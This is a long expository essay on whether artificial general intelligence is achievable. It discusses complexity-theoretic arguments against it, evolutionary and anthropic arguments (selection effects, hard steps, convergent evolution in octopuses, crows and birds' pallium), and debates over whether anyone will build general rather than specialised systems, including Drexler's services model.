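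They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. According to Radboud University's announcement of the article, people had tables that predicted the tides long before they knew what caused them, and nobody would say that the tables explain the tides. This is a good argument against treating a successful imitation as a copy of the mechanism. But a tide table is enough for sailors who only want to know when to leave harbour, and a machine that replicated only the function of intelligence would be enough for people who only want to use it.

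### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

The main published criticism concerns the distribution D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that D has two meanings. Van Rooij and her co-authors introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The reduction works only if M can learn from any distribution, and their appendix does require M to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

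Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they react to contain objects with edges and surfaces. A method could learn this kind of behaviour very well and still be useless on Hirahara's strings. Guerzhoy thinks any method that can learn human behaviour, if one exists, probably has this limitation. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since at least Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learnability, but it leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

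The problem also appears if D means human behaviour and nothing else. Van Rooij and her co-authors grant that some program behaves like a human, and they let Ingenia use any method. One such method ignores the examples and prints that program, which takes almost no time. A real engineer does not know what to print and so could not use this method, but its existence means that AI-by-Learning for human behaviour alone cannot be intractable in the sense the proof uses. Complexity theory measures how hard it is to solve a whole family of cases with one method, and any single fixed case has a fast method with the answer built in.

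Guerzhoy also gives a *reductio ad absurdum*. The mathematics stays the same if you replace human-like AI in the proof with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them, but a neural network did so in 2012. One could object that the photographs are of limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, but the situations people face are of limited size too.

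Language models raise the same difficulty for the claim that existing systems are decoys. Given half a page of ordinary English, which is not a trivially simple situation, a model is far more likely than random choice from a dictionary to continue with a word that a person might have used. Ingenia's standard requires only slightly more than chance, so the model is well above it for one large part of human behaviour. The model may still differ from people in many ways that careful tests can find, but it can pass Ingenia's test despite those differences.

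A small example shows why structure matters so much. Suppose there are eight possible situations, each described by three bits, and the correct response to each is 0 or 1. There are then 256 possible rules. A learner who has seen the correct response to seven situations has narrowed these down to two rules, one giving 0 for the eighth situation and the other giving 1. If every rule was equally likely to begin with, the learner can only guess the eighth response. Results of this kind, called No Free Lunch theorems, show that no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible rules.

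Any learner that does well must favour some rules over others before it sees the data. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for instance, are built to treat a small pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture. This suits photographs, where a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. Guerzhoy argues that a proof that human-like AI is computationally infeasible would have to show that no learner has a bias suited to human behaviour, and nobody has shown this. He accepts that people may never find such a bias, and he does not claim to have proved that AGI is feasible.

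Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. Van Rooij and her co-authors hold that people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper, so examples of human behaviour could include the results of any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and have to write down intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the examples include those steps, and the problem may become unnatural if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and we don't think people less intelligent for that.

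It also isn't clear that people often carry out algorithms very different from those already written as computer code, which a learner could study. Repairing the argument this way would require identifying behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters for being human-like.

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest present the theorem as established and do not discuss the criticism. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the dispute as its example of how formal definitions can expose flaws in a claimed proof. That paper appears on the website of Guerzhoy's department, so it may not be independent.

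### Children and evolution

Children pose a problem for the theorem. A child learns to behave like the people around her, partly by watching and listening to them, and she has fewer and messier examples than Ingenia. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and her co-authors assume, then so is her learning. A proof that no feasible method can learn human behaviour from examples would therefore imply that a child can't learn it from them either.

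Children surely do not start from nothing, because evolution gave them a brain that already favours the right kinds of rule. But the theorem covers every method, including those that start with a suitable bias and those that copy whatever a newborn brain does. If such a bias lets children learn, it could also let a machine learn, and the question becomes how hard it is to find that bias.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to how evolution produced human intelligence, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to match. Natural selection kept whatever survived and reproduced, and in one lineage this resulted in human behaviour. Nor does the theorem apply directly to an engineer who reruns evolution, or who trains a machine on whether it solves problems rather than on whether it solves them as people do. Ingenia's test would count a brilliant chess move as an error if no human would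 play it. So even a repaired proof would rule out only imitating humans, not general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

One can still hold that evolution was extremely lucky. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* hypothesizes that producing an AGI program is intractable, based on what it calls suggestive relations between AGI and NP-completeness. If so, evolution succeeded only for anthropic reasons, meaning that observers could exist only where it had succeeded. The essay splits human intelligence into an easy module and a hard one, and infers that people would have to reverse engineer the brain to get the hard one. The hypothesis is unproven, but it makes infeasibility consistent with the existence of humans.

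### Worst cases and good approximations

NP-hardness concerns worst cases, and many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. If the parcels can be divided equally, a polynomial method can always get the two piles to within one per cent of equal weight, which is good enough for most purposes. A commenter on the essay *paradigms for computation* mentions quicksort, a method for sorting lists, as a case where average performance matters more than the worst case. Quicksort usually sorts a million items in some tens of millions of steps, and it is widely used even though an unlucky list can push that towards a trillion.

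The AI-by-Learning theorem should not be dismissed on the grounds that approximate answers are enough. For some NP-hard problems, finding even a rough answer is NP-hard, and van Rooij has argued with other colleagues that approximation does not rescue intractable Bayesian models of cognition. Her theorem with Guest already allows very poor approximations, since 50.01 per cent is enough. It also allows the learning method to make random choices, and it averages the program's score over situations, so a few exceptionally difficult situations cannot be what makes the problem hard. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern deterministic and fully general solutions. This theorem is restricted to fully general solutions, because the method has to cope with the worst possible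 distribution, but not to deterministic ones.

The reduction also depends on the limit on program length. It would fail if M could return a program longer than k bits, because the promise in Perfect-vs-Chance covers only programs up to that length. Engineers do not need the shortest program that works. Learning theorists found in the 1980s that it can be NP-hard to find a short formula of a particular form that fits some data, but easy to find a longer formula that predicts equally well. Other results, which rest on cryptographic assumptions, suggest that some rules remain hard to learn even when longer programs are allowed. Still, the length limit is another reason why the task's difficulty for arbitrary distributions may be a poor guide to its difficulty for human behaviour.

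Van Rooij herself gave a better way to read such results in 2015. She observed that theories of vision, language, reasoning and planning all tend to become NP-hard when researchers extend them to very general inputs. An NP-hard theory, in her view, may simply cover more inputs than the human capacity does, and its hardness does not show that people cannot see or reason. Researchers should then treat the theory as an overgeneralisation and look for a restricted version that is tractable but still quite general. She thought this would help to map the limits of both human and artificial cognition. AI-by-Learning looks like an overgeneralisation of this kind, since it requires a method that works for every distribution when the engineer needs one that works for the human one. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, qualifies the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions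 on the class of models", but a successful learner would have to supply additional assumptions about what humans are like.

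## The view that evolution shows it can be done

Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, with no plan and no understanding of brains. Many people who expect machines to have it too give this as their main reason. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1978) argued that animal brains show machine intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

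Moravec made the stronger claim that if something has evolved, people can be sure that designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. He reasoned that evolution also has limited resources and has to assemble complicated things from simpler ones. He believed that AI researchers mainly lacked computing power, just as early aviators had mainly lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Once aviators had that engine, they could learn the finer points of aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes. Moravec estimated that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow, but he thought engineers could close that gap in ten years and that machines might match humans by the next decade.

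A reader of an early version disagreed. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) says there is no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. The reader, probably John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file, thought the computers of 1976 might be enough if someone programmed them well.

Moravec seems to have been right about power in the case of flight. Engineers did not have to breed flying machines through generations of crashes, a possibility that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. According to the essay's data, someone could have forecast the aeroplane fairly well from the date at which engines would match bird muscle in power for their weight. But flight is a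 favourable example. Houseflies evolved too, and nobody has built a machine that feeds, heals and reproduces itself as a housefly does. Moravec's general rule is therefore safe only if "not impossibly difficult" allows for a very long wait.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce it within centuries. He concludes that they will, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have some of both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

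Chalmers notes that one could resist this by claiming that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it easier to accept that engineers can do what evolution did, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will deny the premise about evolution instead. Chalmers finds that premise plausible and does not try to estimate how much luck evolution needed.

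### Problem difficulty and evolutionary algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, did try. They began by separating two arguments that are easy to confuse. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
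3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

"Hard" in this argument means that evolution would need extraordinary luck, so almost no planet with life would ever produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4, though premise 4 assumes that somebody will try.

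Premise 3 compares engineers with evolution. *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman's slides for a talk, describes evolution as giving an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it can only explore small improvements near what already exists. Humans have less time and fewer resources, but they can plan and use theory, and they have made fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolved. If intelligent search is generally much faster, intelligence should be easier for engineers to produce than it was for evolution. But the difference in speed may vary from problem to problem, and the housefly suggests that intelligent search sometimes isn't faster.

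Shulman and Bostrom point out that any optimism about engineers' abilities has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone who is optimistic enough won't need the argument, since very clever engineers could solve the problem even if it was extremely hard for evolution. The argument is useful mainly to people who think engineers are somewhat, but not vastly, better than evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but doesn't depend on clever engineers. It adds the premise that people will soon be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match the relevant work of natural selection within a human timescale. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes many random variants of a design, keeps the ones that do best, and varies those again. The argument therefore concerns replication by process, rather than replication by function as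 in the argument from problem difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that enough computing power will be available. They calculate that even another century of the computer industry's usual growth would not supply enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution.

Both arguments depend on premise 2, that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This premise doesn't follow from the fact that humans exist.

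### Why human existence is poor evidence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, workable designs are extremely rare, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Under either hypothesis, all evolved observers who can ask whether intelligence evolved on their planet will find that it did, because the planets where it failed to evolve have no such observers.

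This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers can be observed. *Observer selection effects* lists lucky circumstances that a species might find in its past: a moon that keeps its planet stable, a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets, a freak chemical accident that made the first cells, and many improbable evolutionary steps after that. If intelligence needed such coincidences, every intelligent species would have them in its past, so a species can't learn how common intelligence is by finding them.

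Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. Humans could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. We are a hundred times as likely to find it on Earth if the higher figure is right, so after finding it we should consider that figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one. This reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because intelligence exists on every planet with evolved observers, however hard it is to produce.

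The objection works only if the universe is very large. If the only planets were those in the observable universe, Hard Intelligence would predict no observers anywhere, and the existence of even one civilization would be strong evidence against it. But in some cosmological theories space is infinite, so even events with a probability of one in 10^1000 happen somewhere.

### God's Coin Toss

People disagree about how much a person should infer from the fact that they exist, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, you cannot communicate with anyone, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

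Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the class is in your situation either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only ten people in a thousand are. A room number from one to ten is therefore a hundred times as probable after heads, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

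Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you look at your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, which makes the two equally likely again. They come out equal because ten people are in those rooms whichever way the coin landed.

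| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads once you know it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two hypotheses about evolution correspond to the coin's two outcomes. Under SSA, with a reference class such as evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether it was hard or not. Your own existence therefore favours neither hypothesis, and you would need other evidence to decide between them.

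SIA gives a very different answer. For a given number of living planets, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many observers like you as Hard Intelligence does, so if you started out undecided, SIA implies that you should now consider it about 10^1000 times as likely. Almost no evidence could outweigh that. Even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion (10^24) times as probable, Non-hard Intelligence would still be ahead by a factor of 10^976.

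SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because we observe not only that we exist, but also that humans appeared late in Earth's history and that there is no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilizations would be on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have colonized Earth before humans could evolve. So SIA may favour the view that intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve but appears fairly reliably. It also favours explanations for the lack of visible aliens under which many civilizations like ours exist, such as that interstellar travel is practically impossible.

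One can reasonably doubt a principle that supports such confident conclusions about biology from so little biological evidence. SIA also implies that if you give any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. Both scenarios would then contain infinitely many observers, so counting them would not favour either without a further rule for comparing infinities. Defenders of SIA accept some strange consequences because they think the alternatives are worse. Anyone who finds these consequences too strange needs evidence about evolution that does not depend on SIA.

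### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Because of the selection effect, observers will always find every ability they needed in their own ancestry, but they will not necessarily find the same abilities in other branches of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, therefore remains evidence even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large brains and good memories, and make some use of tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus alternates between probing the bowl and retreating to its lair, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

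Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants' abilities with those of nonhuman great apes. Moravec repeats a story about working elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks so they could steal bananas at night.

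If these abilities evolved independently, then learning, memory and tool use were probably not what made human intelligence hard to evolve, at least once animals had nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this should lower overall confidence that intelligence was hard to evolve, because that confidence is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could have been hard. Suppose you give Hard Intelligence a 50 per cent chance, divided equally among five possible obstacles. If convergent evolution rules out two of them, the chance falls to about 38 per cent, which is still substantial.

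The strength of this evidence depends heavily on whether the animals' brains evolved independently. Moravec noted in 1978 that birds use different parts of the forebrain for abilities that depend on the cortex in mammals, and he took this as a clear case of independent evolution. But bird and mammal brains have some strikingly similar circuits. In both, one group of neurons receives sensory signals through the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), a second group combines them, and a third sends the results out. Birds and mammals might both have inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago, which would make crows much weaker evidence.

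In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, published in *Science* in February 2025, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how these circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the neocortex in mammals. Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles. To learn the order in which the neurons appear, the researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells. In one of the two bird circuits they studied, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. That bird circuit also grows from a different region of the embryo's pallium than the mouse cortex does.

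Their genetic measurements also support this. The inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, are very similar in chicks and mice, but the excitatory neurons that form the three stations of the circuit mature into different types. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that mammals and birds evolved these similar circuits separately. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that the animals share most of their inhibitory types, while excitatory types have diverged except in the regions around the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.

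A third *Science* paper from the same month, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), complicates this a little. It compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type, and found that some excitatory neurons in birds resemble neurons deep in the mammalian cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had noticed a similar exception, and their conclusion also depends on the assumption that inherited circuits keep an inherited way of developing. They studied how chicks process sensory signals, not how crows solve problems. Still, the three papers make it less likely that birds and mammals are clever because they inherited the same finished circuit.

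### What common ancestors might hide

The animals could still owe their intelligence to less visible luck in a shared ancestor. Eyes have evolved in many lineages with very different structures, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the common ancestor of humans and octopuses may similarly have made large brains possible later. All its descendants would have inherited that feature, so we could not tell from the number of clever species among them how improbable it was. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, although some biologists think that comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, evolved theirs separately.

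A lucky environment could also have helped every lineage at once. If large brains on land became possible only after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, elephants and crows owe their intelligence to the same accident as humans. This kind of luck matters less for the argument about machines, because an engineer doesn't need an asteroid or a stable moon. Luck in the design of the first neurons would matter more, because an engineer who didn't know what was special about that design might fail to reproduce it.

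The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence has no convergent examples. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this may not mean much. They say humans have caused mass extinctions, including that of all other hominids, and become the dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from reaching it, most civilizations will be alone on their planet even if the last step is easy. The absence of a second human-like species is therefore weak evidence that the step was hard, but it also means that nobody can use convergence to show that the step was easy.

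Gradual progress before and after a lucky step could also hide that step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a scenario in which ordinary selection improved one part of the mind while a crude rule of thumb did the work of another. A far better replacement for the rule of thumb then appeared by luck, and the part that had already evolved began to use it. An observer looking back would see the long preparation and might think the whole process had been gradual. This is speculation, but the evidence from crows and octopuses doesn't rule it out.

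Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of crows and chimpanzees, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

### Hard steps and the date of human arrival

When humans evolved is another kind of evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years, so humans appeared roughly four fifths of the way through the time available. If they had appeared in the first 1 per cent of it, that might have been evidence that intelligence evolves very easily.

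The physicist Brandon Carter drew a stronger conclusion in 1983. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve depends on biology, and the time a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star, so there is no reason, before looking at the evidence, to expect the two times to be similar. If intelligence typically took much less time than Earth had, humans would probably have appeared far earlier. Either the two times are similar by coincidence, or intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and humans were lucky. Carter thought the latter more likely, which implies that intelligent life is rare.

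In his model, the luck is concentrated in a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions that are each so improbable that they would not be expected within a planet's habitable lifetime. Candidates include the origin of life, the first complex cells and the appearance of human-level intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson explained their odd effect on timing using an analogy with locks. Suppose someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In a typical success, the three hardest locks might take 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and you could not tell from these times which was the hardest.

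This is because a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in any minute of the hour. If it does open within the hour, you can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from when it opened. In attempts that succeed within the hour, a lock that takes a million years on average typically takes about as long to open as one that takes ten hours on average.

The times can, however, reveal roughly how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to t^n. So among planets that complete them all within the habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is about

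$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

With t/T at four fifths and seven hard steps, this comes to 21 per cent, the figure Hanson calculated. With twenty steps it would be about 1 per cent. The steps also tend to divide the whole period into intervals of similar length, including the one after the last step. About a fifth of Earth's habitable period is left, which fits four hard steps best. Carter's upper limit was three, because he used an older and longer estimate of how long Earth would stay habitable.

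Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and so is a cluster of them near the end. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were seven in all and the last produced humans, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is less than 1 per cent. But one hard step would be enough to make human intelligence very rare, and we cannot tell from the timing whether there was one.

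The timing of evolution would also not reveal whether most nervous systems are dead ends. Suppose most planets quickly evolve some kind of nervous system, but only a few kinds can ever support human-level intelligence, and the first to evolve takes over. Observers would then exist only on planets where one of those few kinds evolved first, and evolution there would seem to have proceeded at a normal pace.

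*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extended Carter's argument by using the dates of several transitions instead of only the date when humans appeared. It started with deliberately vague assumptions about how long each transition takes, updated them on the fossil record, and concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. As the lock example shows, the dates can hardly distinguish an expected time of a hundred billion years from one of a trillion trillion years, so confidence in the very large numbers must come mostly from the starting assumptions.

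They noted that a different model might explain the long delays without rare chance events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. In their model, there may have been no hard steps, and each transition happened reasonably soon after conditions on Earth's surface allowed it. For example, animals as active as humans need plenty of oxygen, and the atmosphere has had close to its present level for only about the last tenth of the planet's history. Humans would then have appeared late because Earth was not suitable for them earlier.

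People usually call a transition improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving fossils, or that the first organisms to make the transition may have kept others from doing so. Both explanations seem plausible. They show that hard steps are not needed to explain why a transition appears only once, but hard steps may still have occurred. Better evidence about when the conditions for each transition arose could test their model, since a long delay between suitable conditions and the transition would count against it.

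This dispute matters less for building intelligent machines than for the search for aliens. If the origin of life was an extraordinary accident, almost every planet is lifeless, but an engineer with a computer can skip that step, along with the evolution of complex cells and the wait for oxygen. A hard step matters to the engineer only if it involved the design of brains.

### From possible to easy

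Evolution is a mechanical process, and it made brains out of ordinary matter, so a physical system can have general intelligence. This is true even if only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produces such brains, because they still work there and the people who have them can study how. Someone who agrees with Penrose that the brain depends on processes no computer can simulate may accept all this and still deny that a digital computer could be intelligent. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. It is very hard to believe both that the brain is a physical mechanism and that nothing artificial could ever match it.

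The conclusion that engineers will find the task manageable also requires the premise that evolution did not need extreme luck to produce the brain. For those who accept SIA, it overwhelmingly supports this premise. Under SSA, the evidence moderately supports it for the evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows, and much less for the evolution from there to human intelligence.

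The argument also requires that engineers can search for such a design much better than natural selection did, or that they will have enough computing power to repeat its search. Neither follows from any fact about evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on every planet with life, it might still take billions of years and a world full of animals each time. We can learn only from the record of engineering whether people have a more efficient way to produce it.

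## The view that no one will seriously try

Some people think cheaper machines could do every job that a general intelligence could do, so they predict that nobody will pay to build one, even if engineers find an efficient way to do it. Others think general intelligence is a bad goal and recommend that researchers drop it. That recommendation can be right even if everybody ignores it, so it is weak evidence of what people will do. It may even be evidence against the prediction, since people rarely campaign against a project that nobody wants.

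### AI's turn to narrow problems

For several decades, the prediction that no one would seriously try seemed right. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that after early hype and failed forecasts, researchers had gradually left the large questions for practical, manageable ones. Some regretted this, but many others saw it as a sign that the field was maturing, and many had given up on thinking machines even as a distant goal.

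The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had made the same complaint a year earlier in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He argued that real human-level AI could automate most paid jobs. He wanted researchers to build one system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, instead of a special system for each. Wang, who was developing a general-purpose reasoning system, likewise wanted to build a general-purpose child and let it grow into a special-purpose adult. He noted that people had proposed this many times, Turing among them, but that engineers had not explored it enough.

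Wang accepted that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always one made for that problem. But he doubted that researchers could collect enough of these solutions and derive a general one from them, because each mixes general principles with tricks that work only in its own domain.

A field can neglect general intelligence for a generation. But researchers turned away largely because the ambitious projects had failed, and that reason would disappear if a general method started to work. Wang and a few others also kept trying throughout, though probably with far fewer resources than a serious attempt would need.

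### The price of a specialised tool

Another argument for narrow systems is economic and doesn't depend on past failures. Customers mostly pay for help with particular problems, and a law firm that wants software to read contracts gains nothing if the software can also diagnose a rash. *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, a forum post, compares this with how companies hire. A start-up may begin with generalists, but as it grows it hires developers, designers and lawyers, because each has spent years building skills a generalist can't match.

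Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, put numbers on the advantage in 2025. The computation C needed to train a language model grows with the number of its weights, N, multiplied by the amount of training text, D. For the best results, developers increase the text in proportion to the weights, so

$$C \propto N \times D \propto N^{2}$$

A model with a tenth of the weights therefore takes about a hundredth of the computation to train. Drexler points out in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that the computation used to train one model with 500 billion weights could train a hundred models with 50 billion each. Together these would have ten times as many weights as the large model, and each would take much less computation to run.

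But these figures cover only computation. Somebody also has to decide what each specialist model is for, collect its training data and check its answers. Drexler says that the people with the knowledge to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and that they rarely know how to train models. If each specialist model took a million dollars' worth of their time, ten thousand would cost ten billion dollars before anyone had trained them, and a company might do better to train one model on everything. Drexler concedes that such costs have made scaling up general models "the path of least resistance", though he expects AI assistants to bring the costs down.

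Developers have mostly chosen to build general models. In the 2010s they usually trained one model to translate, another to summarise and another to answer questions. A single LLM now does all three and writes code as well. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained its own model, with 50 billion weights, on text that was about half financial. Within months, researchers reported that GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, beat it on several financial tests. Size probably explains part of this. But reading contracts, translating and giving medical advice all require understanding language, which a general model has to learn only once.

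Specialised systems are still the better choice for some tasks. Playing chess well doesn't require an LLM, and Drexler notes that the strongest models for vision, speech recognition and robot control are small beside the largest language models. But many of today's specialised tools are general models fine-tuned for one use. Demand for cheap tools has therefore given companies a reason to build the general model first, contrary to the economic argument's prediction.

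### Drexler's services model

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that even a customer with a completely new problem, for which nobody has made a tool yet, needs only a large enough set of services rather than a general machine. Research and development consists of tasks, and as AI systems take over more and more of them, the available services will include developing new services.

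Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. One service finds out what the doctors need, others design and train the program, and rival services look for faults in the result. The finished program can read scans without having to keep learning or know how to make other programs. Drexler calls the end point of this development comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a talk in January 2019, he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI.

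He contrasted this with the AGI agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. People argue that such agents are unavoidable because self-improving AI will turn into one, or because an agent would be too valuable to resist. Drexler replied that separate tools can speed up AI research without any of them modifying itself, and that services would supply whatever an agent could. Since armies and companies would get what they want from services, he found the practical incentives to build an AGI agent surprisingly weak.

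Nevertheless, Drexler thought it likely that someone would build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realize that dream. He expected scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations to motivate them, and he noted that powerful AI services would make the job easier. His model therefore supports the view that nobody will try only if people act solely on practical motives, which he did not believe. The model is also partly advice, since he thought services would be safer than agents as well as easier to build.

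Drexler wrote this just before LLMs became prominent. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years later, still accepts much of the model but objects that it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In his own update after four years, Drexler agreed that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas LLMs provide many services from one general technology. He had also argued that packing every ability into one agent would be needlessly complex, and he now thought LLMs had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable, but he said their development "seems likely".

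People disagree about how well Drexler's CAIS model has held up. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thinks the trend is towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would suggest. They may be counting different things, since only a few companies train the leading models, but each model runs in many copies and roles, often with search engines and other programs attached.

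Drexler's more recent essays fit this mixture better. *Orchestrating Intelligence* expects large general models to remain as coordinators that assign work to smaller specialist models, making generality a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and allows that people may still develop unified agents. But if the coordinator has to understand any request and decide which specialist should handle it, somebody has to build a very general model. The revised services model therefore gives much less support to the prediction that no one will try.

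### The person as the bottleneck

In Drexler's model, people still choose the goals and judge the results. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people out of these roles. He calls a program a tool if, like Google Maps, it works out the best route but leaves the driving to a person, and an agent if it would carry out the plan itself.

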